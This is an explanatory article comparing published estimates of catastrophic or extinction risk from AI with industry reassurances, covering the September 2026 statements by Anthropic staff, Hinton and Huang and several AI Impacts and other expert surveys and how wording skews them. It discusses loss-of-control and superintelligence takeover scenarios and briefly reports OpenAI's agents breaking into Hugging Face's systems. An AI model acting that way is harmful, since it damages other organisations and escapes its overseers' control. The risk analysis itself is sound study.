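# Weighing Expert Estimates of Catastrophic AI Risk Against Industry Optimism

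## The warnings, the reassurances and the words they use

An estimate of catastrophic AI risk is the probability someone assigns to artificial intelligence killing all humans, permanently taking away their control over the future, or doing harm on a comparable scale. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Researchers, company executives and forecasters have published figures ranging from zero to almost 100%. Many of the low ones express industry optimism, which here means the view among people who build, fund or sell AI that the danger is negligible or that they will manage it as development goes on. Most of the debate is about systems that do not exist yet, especially superintelligence, an AI more capable than the smartest humans.

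The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* traces the dispute to online forums of the 1990s, before the companies now at its centre existed. It reached a wide public in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it too. The statement gave no probability or date, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

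### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first large stage of teaching a model from data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that those who build AI sincerely think that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints the thread at length.

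That sentence reports what his colleagues think, and it uses the word "could" without giving a number. Two days later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, accepted that Coxon was in a position to report what people inside the laboratories think. But he saw less reason to trust those people on how the world works outside their technical field.

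Less than two hours after Coxon's thread, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted that the chance of AI killing all humans was more than 10% "within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system do what its makers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes the post. Financial Express stresses that Anthropic has not adopted Hubinger's figure as a forecast.

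The figure also concerns future systems rather than Claude as it stands. In a follow-up, Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said he feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then build the next. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying "Right now there's no risk of extinction," according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that the company's own August risk assessment had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from automated AI research as low, with less confidence than before. Anthropic can publish that assessment and employ Hubinger without contradiction, because the assessment covers the models it has and Hubinger is talking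 about the ones he expects.

On 9 September the BBC's *Newsnight* interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning and had left Google in 2023. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked whether he would put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* reports his reply that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* also quotes him as saying that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. Because Derbyshire had supplied the 10%, Hinton's answer is an endorsement of Hubinger's number, not a fully independent estimate.

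The replies were just as blunt. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports on an interview with Huang, the chip maker's chief executive. He put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 0%, though Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?* notes that he did not call AI free of risk. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now head of his own company, AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* reports that Donald Trump called the fears a "hoax". Optimists' reasons, among them that people usually find and fix such problems as they emerge, deserve a full discussion of their own.

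Some of these views conflicted less than they seemed to. Huang and Marcus rejected extinction by 2030, the date Coxon gave, while Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. A person could rule out extinction by 2030 and still put the risk by 2036 above 10%, particularly if the danger depends on machines that nobody has built yet. The dates are also easily confused. In the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article, Anthropic researchers put the risk at more than 10% for "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to a little over three.

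### What "doom" covers

The event that p(doom) refers to varies, as does the date. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Four terms distinguish these outcomes.

*Extinction* means the death of all humans, so a disaster that killed nine people in ten would not count.

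*Permanent disempowerment* means that humans survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose control over their future, and no later generation can regain that control.

*Catastrophe* means very large harm short of extinction. Each study chooses its own threshold for how large, so a figure for "catastrophe" is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

*Loss of control* means AI systems acting outside human direction, with no clear way for people to regain control. The term describes how a disaster might start more than how it might end. Axios distinguishes it from a second broad route to disaster, in which humans stay in charge of a very powerful AI and use it as a weapon. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that Bengio chairs, found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Journalists also use the phrase more loosely, for incidents such as OpenAI's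 agents breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

The difference matters even when reading a headline. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His statement is alarming, but it is about loss of control, and the word "extinction" comes from the headline.

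Hinton's best-known estimate is 10–20%, but three sources attach it to three different events. In *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), it is the chance that AI causes "societal collapse". In NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, it is the chance of catastrophic harm. In Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026), it is the chance of human extinction in the coming decades, which is far more severe than societal collapse.

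### Individual estimates

The table lists some of the statements in circulation in September 2026. "Not stated" means the cited report does not give the detail, though the speaker may have given it elsewhere.

| Speaker and employer | Estimate | Event | Time span | Date of statement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.99% | "Doom", not defined | Not stated | Not stated | Axios |
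| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Near-certainty, no figure | Death of everyone, if labs build superhuman AI with present methods | Not stated | 2025 (book with Nate Soares) | IBTimes Australia |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | "Catastrophic outcome" | Not stated | Not stated | Axios |
| Elon Musk, head of the company behind the Grok models | About 20% | "Doom", not defined | Not stated | Not stated | Axios |
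| Geoffrey Hinton, left Google in 2023 | 10–20% | Varies by report | Mostly not stated | By September 2026 | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | Death of all humans | A decade | 9 September 2026 | NDTV Profit |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Death of all humans | Next decade | 9 September 2026 | CBS News |
| Paul Christiano, employer not stated | "Meaningful risk", no figure | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | September 2026 | Chivers |
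| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "A lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust, no figure | "Doom", not defined | Not stated | Not stated | Axios |
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | 0% | Human extinction | By 2030 | September 2026 | Attack of the Fanboy |

Few rows give estimates for the same question. A larger collection, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, warns readers to compare its figures with caution because definitions of doom, time spans and conditions all vary.

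The conditions are easy to overlook. Yudkowsky's near-certainty applies *if* someone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Hubinger's figure has no "if", so it has to include the chance that nobody builds such a thing in time. Leaving other routes to extinction aside, one can write

P(extinction by 2036) = P(superintelligence by 2036) × P(extinction by 2036, given superintelligence by then).

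Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 and puts the second factor at 20%, which makes the product 10%. Someone else who agrees about the 20% but gives superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving by then ends up at 1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten even though they agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

### A number for something that has never happened

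Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction the way they can check a forecaster's 10% chance of rain, by counting how often it rained on the days she gave that forecast. Human extinction has not happened, and no one would survive it to check the estimate.

A probability estimate for such an event expresses how strongly someone believes that it will happen. The standard interpretation compares it to a random draw, so a person who says 10% should find the event about as likely as drawing the single black ball from a bag of ten. A person's estimates should also be consistent with each other. Extinction within a decade cannot be more probable than extinction at any time, and extinction cannot be more probable than a wider "doom" that includes it. Hubinger's figure thus commits him to at least 10% for doom in the broad sense, whereas Amodei's 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome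 would be consistent with an extinction figure far below 10%. Checking for consistency only reveals beliefs that contradict each other, and a person's estimates can pass that check and still be badly wrong.

Hinton himself told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" and is reporting a "gut feeling". Axios prints the remark beside his own estimate of 10–20%. He says in Infobae that the purpose of giving figures is to say that the risk is serious, and that if somebody tells you a bus has a 10% chance of crashing, you do not get on it. Still, he has called 1% very foolish, so he does not treat every guess as equally good.

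Hinton has therefore largely conceded Huang's complaint, reported by Scribner, that the 10% is "not grounded on science". The complaint applies equally to Huang's own figure, since no body of data yields 0% either. A literal zero is also a stronger claim than 10%, because it leaves no room for being mistaken. Huang may only have meant that the possibility is too remote to discuss, as when people say there is no chance of rain. In that case his number is also a signal, but one of reassurance.

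### Who is on which side

Some of the worried people in the table work in the AI industry, so readers cannot settle the question by discounting the industry's views. Amodei and Musk run AI companies, and Hubinger works for one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the present calls for "extreme caution". According to CBS News, more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace the most advanced AI work.

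Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, went further and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He offered no count, so this is one insider's impression. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered posts from other current and former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who backed Coxon. The article chose them because they were alarmed, so it cannot show how common alarm is among their colleagues. That would take surveys. Not all of those quoted gave a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the current pace "frankly terrifying" and said that he did not know what his probabilities were on literal extinction.

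Some of the firmest sceptics are academics. Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University. Attack of the Fanboy names him, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, as doubting that today's neural networks show that uncontrollable superintelligence is imminent. Marcus does not sell chips, and he thinks the companies are reckless. He also thinks nobody in the worried camp has carefully explained how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting humans gone to killing all of them. But the highest figure in the table also comes from a university. Company staff and executives may have motives to sound alarmed as well as calm, so knowing where someone works is not enough to tell whether to adjust that person's estimate up or down.

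Yampolskiy's 99.99% means odds of 9,999 to 1 in favour of doom, and a 10% estimate means odds of 9 to 1 against, so the odds differ by a factor of about 90,000. Some people put the risk at zero. Part of that gap comes from estimates that cover different events and dates, and careful reading can remove it. The rest depends on questions whose answers a reader without technical training cannot check, such as whether today's alignment methods will work on a system cleverer than its designers. Looking for the best-qualified person to trust does not help much. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research on which current AI rests, and Forlini describes LeCun as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned.

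## What surveys of AI experts have found

Surveys give a different kind of evidence from the opinions of individual experts such as Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who disagree. The organisers put the same question to hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom have never given an interview about catastrophic AI risk. The results depend heavily on whom they ask. On closely similar questions, the median (middle) answer was 10% among authors at leading AI conferences, 25% among leaders in AI safety and around 50% in the audience at a Harvard event.

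### The AI Impacts series

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of such surveys. It invites AI researchers who publish at the top AI conferences and journals. "AI researcher" here means anyone who publishes technical work on AI, whether or not they have studied its risks, while "safety researcher" means someone whose job is to study or reduce those risks.

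| Round | Who answered | Outcome in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 researchers | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of machines that outdo humans at every task | Median 5% |
| Summer 2022 | 738 researchers, 17% of about 4,271 contacted | The same | 48% gave at least a 10% chance |
| October 2023 | 2,778 researchers, a response rate of 15% | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
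| December 2024 | 1,580 researchers, after a response rate of 10% | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 round, which asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave a probability for each of five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The five medians add up to only 80% because each was calculated separately, so together they need not match any one respondent's answers. Half of the respondents gave no more than a 40% chance that the theory behind the fear of catastrophe, an intelligence explosion in which machines rapidly design better machines, was broadly correct.

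The survey question that drew headlines in 2023 was how likely advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a later study that reused the question, gives its wording and the results in the table. The question has no deadline. It also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of a researcher's 5% estimate is for each.

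About 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. This is consistent with their median estimate of a 5% chance of disaster, since someone can expect a good outcome and still give disaster a small chance.

### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, the month Coxon resigned. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had over a thousand more respondents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, describes the survey in detail. The organisers wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning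 Research*. They received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

Asked the general question about extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The organisers also used two other wordings. Across all three, 1,489 people answered, giving a mean of 18.2%; 51% of them gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gives 1,489 as the number who answered a single question. According to Portfolio's fuller account, it is the total for all three wordings, so the often-quoted median of 10% is based on fewer answers.

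The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the other figures moved much less. The mean rose by about two percentage points. The share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction was 48% in 2022, between 38% and 51% in 2023 depending on the question, and 51% in 2024. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 1%, 5% and 10%, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% once slightly more than half of the answers reach that level. Researchers seem to have become somewhat more worried, but by much less than the doubled median suggests.

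Respondents' expectations about the technology shifted further. In 2016 they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2061, and in 2024 they gave it an even chance by 2042. Wording can change the answer greatly, since the 2024 date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Earlier arrival alone need not raise estimates of extinction risk when the question sets no deadline, but it does leave less time to make the machines safe.

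The survey median and Hubinger's estimate are both near 10%, but his covers only extinction within ten years. A researcher could answer 10% on the questionnaire and put the chance of extinction within ten years at 1% without contradiction. The survey therefore shows that serious worry is common among people who publish on AI, but not that half of them share his forecast.

The survey also missed some of the people whose opinions caused the September row. According to Portfolio, the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws its list from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and were given well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

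### Who replies

Nine out of ten researchers on the December 2024 list did not answer. If their views differ from those of the researchers who replied, the published numbers are wrong for the field as a whole, even if the number of replies is large. This error is called non-response bias.

A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) explained how nonresponse might have biased its results. Many AI researchers do not seem much concerned about AI risk, and they may never have opened the 2023 survey. If they had, they would probably have given lower estimates. Others may decline because they reject the premise of the questions, and each refusal slightly raises the share of respondents who accept it.

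AI Impacts also has its own view of AI risk. Its blog includes a post called *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*. That does not make its calculations wrong, but it gives sceptical researchers a reason to ignore its survey invitations.

The organisers have checked for this problem by using what they know about everyone they invited to compare response rates between groups. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues), which covers the 2023 survey, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. This kind of check can show whether one type of researcher was much more willing to answer than another, but not whether worried people within each group were more willing than their unworried colleagues, because nobody knows what the non-respondents think.

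In the worst case, nonresponse bias makes the 2024 survey nearly useless. The share of people on its list who would put the risk of extinction at 10% or more could be anywhere from about 4% to about 96%, depending on what those who did not answer the extinction questions would have said. Less extreme assumptions are more informative. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as the rest, their true share would be about 34% instead of 51%, and the true median would be below 10%.

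If worried researchers were only 5% of those emailed, they must have been about twenty times as likely to answer as everyone else, with roughly three-quarters of them replying against 4% of the rest. That is hard to believe of an emailed questionnaire. Non-response could easily have raised the median estimate from 5% to 10%, but it is a poor explanation for all of the worried researchers.

The bias need not run in that direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that expert surveys include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. But this optimism is about how far AI will advance, and people who expect it to advance very far may find that prospect wonderful or terrifying.

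Another doubt about the 2023 survey is that only 1,321 of its 2,778 participants answered the famous question, which had a median of 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that everyone who completed the survey received two of four questions about outcomes like extinction. Three of the four had a median of 5% and the other had a median of 10%, so the result does not depend on the wording of one question. But this does not address non-response, since the people who ignored the email answered none of the four.

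### Other groups of experts

Leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and in the study of threats to humanity's survival answered a survey before attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. In February 2026, 59 of them gave answers they were willing to make public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. They gave artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities, an even chance of arriving by 2033.

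The safety leaders' median of 25% is two and a half times that of the conference authors, even though only the safety leaders' question had a deadline. There are two obvious explanations. People who think the risk is small rarely build a career on it, so few of them become safety leaders. Safety leaders have also spent years on a question that many conference authors may have considered for a few minutes, and perhaps that thinking raised their estimates. A single survey at a summit cannot separate these explanations, because both are consistent with the result. Separating them would require following researchers from before they took up the subject to see whether their estimates changed.

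The Harvard result probably owes more to selection. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, researchers put a slightly reworded version of the 2023 AI Impacts question to the audience of a public event on AI risk. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and they answered after more than two years of further AI progress. Even so, the most natural explanation is that people who attend an event about AI and extinction are already worried about it.

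Interviews with insiders have the same weakness to a greater degree. The non-profit Palisade Research released filmed conversations with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and, according to SMARTmania, admits that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are good evidence that some well-placed people hold these views, but they can't be used to estimate how many do.

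*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 international experts, run in late 2025 by a team led from MIT. In a Delphi study, participants answer, see how the group answered, and can then revise their answers. Assuming business as usual, the experts judged that 18 of the 24 AI risks they rated each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. The outcomes they were rating are far milder than these alarming numbers suggest.

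Catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths would be about one in 8,000 people now alive, and Hurricane Katrina alone did over $100 billion of damage. An expert could therefore think several such disasters likely and extinction nearly impossible. A headline that put "experts see 10% risk of AI catastrophe" beside the AI Impacts median would be comparing disasters that could be as limited as Katrina with human extinction.

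Experts in the Delphi study also rated the same risks on the assumption that governments and companies take practical measures against them, which the extinction surveys leave out. The number of risks rated above 10% fell from 18 to five. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. So these experts think much of the danger depends on what people do about it, which a single p(doom) figure doesn't show.

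Experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to bodies such as governments and regulators. In the survey, responsibility combined an actor's obligation to act, its ability to act, and its part in causing the harm.

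### Three per cent and ten per cent

Sceptics can cite a survey that seems to show the opposite. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, meaning extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, as their main worry, according to Portfolio.

Respondents to the UCL question named their biggest worry, while respondents to the AI Impacts question estimated a probability. Suppose a hundred researchers all put extinction or disempowerment at 10% and are all certain that AI will flood the internet with fakes. Without contradicting themselves, 97 of them could name the fakes as their biggest worry and only three could name extinction. An open question also picks up only what comes to mind first, and fake videos are in the news every week.

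The 2024 AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern within a single sample. Respondents rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The top concern was AI that makes false information easier to spread, which 83% said deserves substantial or extreme concern, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 77%. Dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian control of populations and growing inequality were each at around 70%, and powerful AI with badly set goals was at 46%. If AI Impacts had asked respondents to name only their chief worry, extinction might well have ranked low there too.

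Sceptics can still object that somebody who truly believed everyone has a 10% chance of dying would surely worry about that more than deepfakes. Perhaps people answer 10% only because they have to give a number, and their answers to the open question better reflect what they believe. One piece of evidence against that reading is that 46% of the researchers called for at least substantial concern about badly aimed AI when they weren't asked for a probability. People may also believe in a large risk but worry more about a smaller one because the smaller one is already happening or falls within their own line of work, and the AI Impacts question sets no date for the larger one.

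The UCL figure shows that the field as a whole is not preoccupied with extinction, though a reader who had read only the September posts from Anthropic staff might have assumed that it was. But the 3% cannot be converted into a probability of extinction, and it is not the share of researchers who take the possibility seriously.

The worried half of researchers don't agree on a remedy either. In the 2024 survey, 34% of respondents said a faster global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed far more about research, with 72% wanting more or much more work on AI safety.

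### Wide disagreement and few zeros

In the 2024 answers, roughly half of the researchers put the risk below 10%, a quarter put it between 10% and 25%, and a quarter put it at 25% or higher. The median was 10%, but the researchers did not agree on that figure.

Language models, by contrast, seem to have settled on an estimate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among the human researchers. These estimates add little independent evidence, because developers train the models on human writing, which now contains many estimates of p(doom).

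Few AI experts seem to dismiss catastrophic risk outright. In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, including work not yet peer-reviewed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. Asked whether an AI capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found it very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and only 7.8% not at all plausible. The sample is small, and "major risk" is much vaguer than extinction, so the 7.8% is at best a rough sign of how many experts would reject the possibility outright. Almost half of the respondents still expected AI to have a fairly good or very good effect on humanity in the long run.

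In the much larger 2023 AI Impacts survey, 48% of the researchers who thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

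## How the question and the averaging change the number

Several of the best-known estimates of AI risk are near 10%, but they cover different events over different periods and rest on different assumptions about what people will do to prevent those events. The similar numbers therefore don't confirm each other.

| Whose estimate | Figure | Event | Time span | Condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
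| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Death of all humans | Next decade | None stated | CBS News |
| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 | 10% (median) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | None stated | Portfolio |
| Experts in the MIT-led Delphi study | Over 10% for each of 18 risks (panel means) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Late 2025 to late 2030 | Governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
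| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | "Catastrophic outcome", not defined | Not stated | Not stated | Axios |

Hubinger's figure is a minimum, so 11% and 60% would both fit it. His wording is also ambiguous about what the figure measures. In the post that CBS News quotes, he wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and then that "it is >10% within the next decade". Literally, that might mean the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is larger than the chance that it does so. He probably meant the chance that it happens, and most reporters interpreted it that way.

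The time span of a risk estimate matters a great deal. If the danger were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, or 65% over a century. The median answer in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, when the question set a deadline of a century, was 5%, which would be only about 0.5% per decade. Hubinger's estimate would then be about twenty times the survey's, though 10% and 5% look close. The danger is unlikely to be constant, since it depends on when (and whether) someone builds a superintelligence, but a sensible comparison still has to account for the different deadlines.

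The Delphi figure applies to each risk separately. The experts' highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design. The chance that *at least one* of the risks causes a catastrophe can't be lower than that. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the risks overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that an AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. It also warns that small changes to the thresholds could move a risk across the 10% line, and that the thresholds may not be equally severe. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

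The conditions are harder to compare, because two of the four estimates come with none and Axios gives none for Amodei. Anyone answering the AI Impacts question has to guess what governments and companies will do, and two people who agree about the technology may guess differently. A comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that some optimistic forecasts surely allow for governments banning or severely restricting AI. Using such a forecast to argue against regulation would be a mistake, since the forecaster may expect regulation to prevent the disaster. The Harvard event's organisers excluded such restrictions by adding the word "unimpeded" to the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists that change among the possible reasons for the audience's much higher estimates.

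### Four wordings in one survey

The 2023 AI Impacts survey allows a cleaner comparison, because the organisers assigned different wordings to researchers at random. Each researcher received one of the first three questions in the table below and also the last, which asked them to divide 100% among the five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. Sandkühler and colleagues report these results:

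| What researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" effect of high-level machine intelligence, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

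The second row should not be higher than the first. A disaster caused by people failing to control AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than all the kinds together. No researcher contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both questions. But with samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap this wide between the means less than one time in a hundred, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern.

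Perhaps naming a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine. Or perhaps some researchers misread the question as asking how likely disaster would be *if* humans couldn't control advanced AI, which would justify a higher number. We can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

Adding a deadline of 100 years barely changed the answers. This may be because researchers who expect a disaster mostly expect it this century, or because many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

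The last row is the most surprising, because its mean estimate of 9% is well below the 16.2% for the general question. Researchers answering it had to assume that somebody will build high-level machine intelligence, which should make disaster more likely than if it might never be built. Their estimate was probably lower partly because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so giving more to disaster meant giving less to the others. Researchers asked only about extinction don't have to estimate how likely the good outcomes are.

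Estimates of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. Some researchers were given fixed probabilities and asked in how many years each would be reached, while others were given fixed years and asked for the probabilities. The estimated chance reached 50% after 17 years in the first format and 34 in the second. The organisers gave both formats equal weight because they do not know which is more accurate.

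Better wording would not remove all the disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that differing definitions explain only part of the dispute over when artificial general intelligence will arrive. People in the same organisation with similar training and the same data still reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

### Does the survey presuppose the threat?

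Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought that almost any answers to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. He would rather see researchers analyse each risk carefully than say how much everyone should worry.

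Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen or what the AI could do by then.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Her later AI Impacts FAQ adds that even unreliable guesses are enough to disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. She also points out that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction.

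Dietterich's point about assuming high-level machine intelligence is fair, but it can't explain the headline result. The three questions about extinction or disempowerment do not include that assumption, and the question that does include it produced the lowest mean.

His broader objection is harder to answer. Asking people for a probability of extinction encourages them to treat it as a live possibility, and the survey does not ask them to justify their figure. It gives equal weight to a researcher who has spent years on the problem and one who has just thought of a number. Grace accepts that the answers are rough estimates and says they call for more dedicated analysis. She also concedes that the survey leaves it unclear which disasters people have in mind, which is part of van Erven's complaint. Some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and she thinks literal extinction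 may account for only a small share of the probability.

Dietterich and Grace therefore disagree more about whether collecting the numbers is useful than about how accurate they are. The survey is good evidence that many researchers refuse to rule out disaster, but much weaker evidence that the chance is 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it changed the format of the answer. When it asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100, as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up with the same sample, it first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million.

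The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Sandkühler and colleagues cite the experiment as a warning about their own results, and say that estimates of existential risk from AI also differed by a factor of almost a million.

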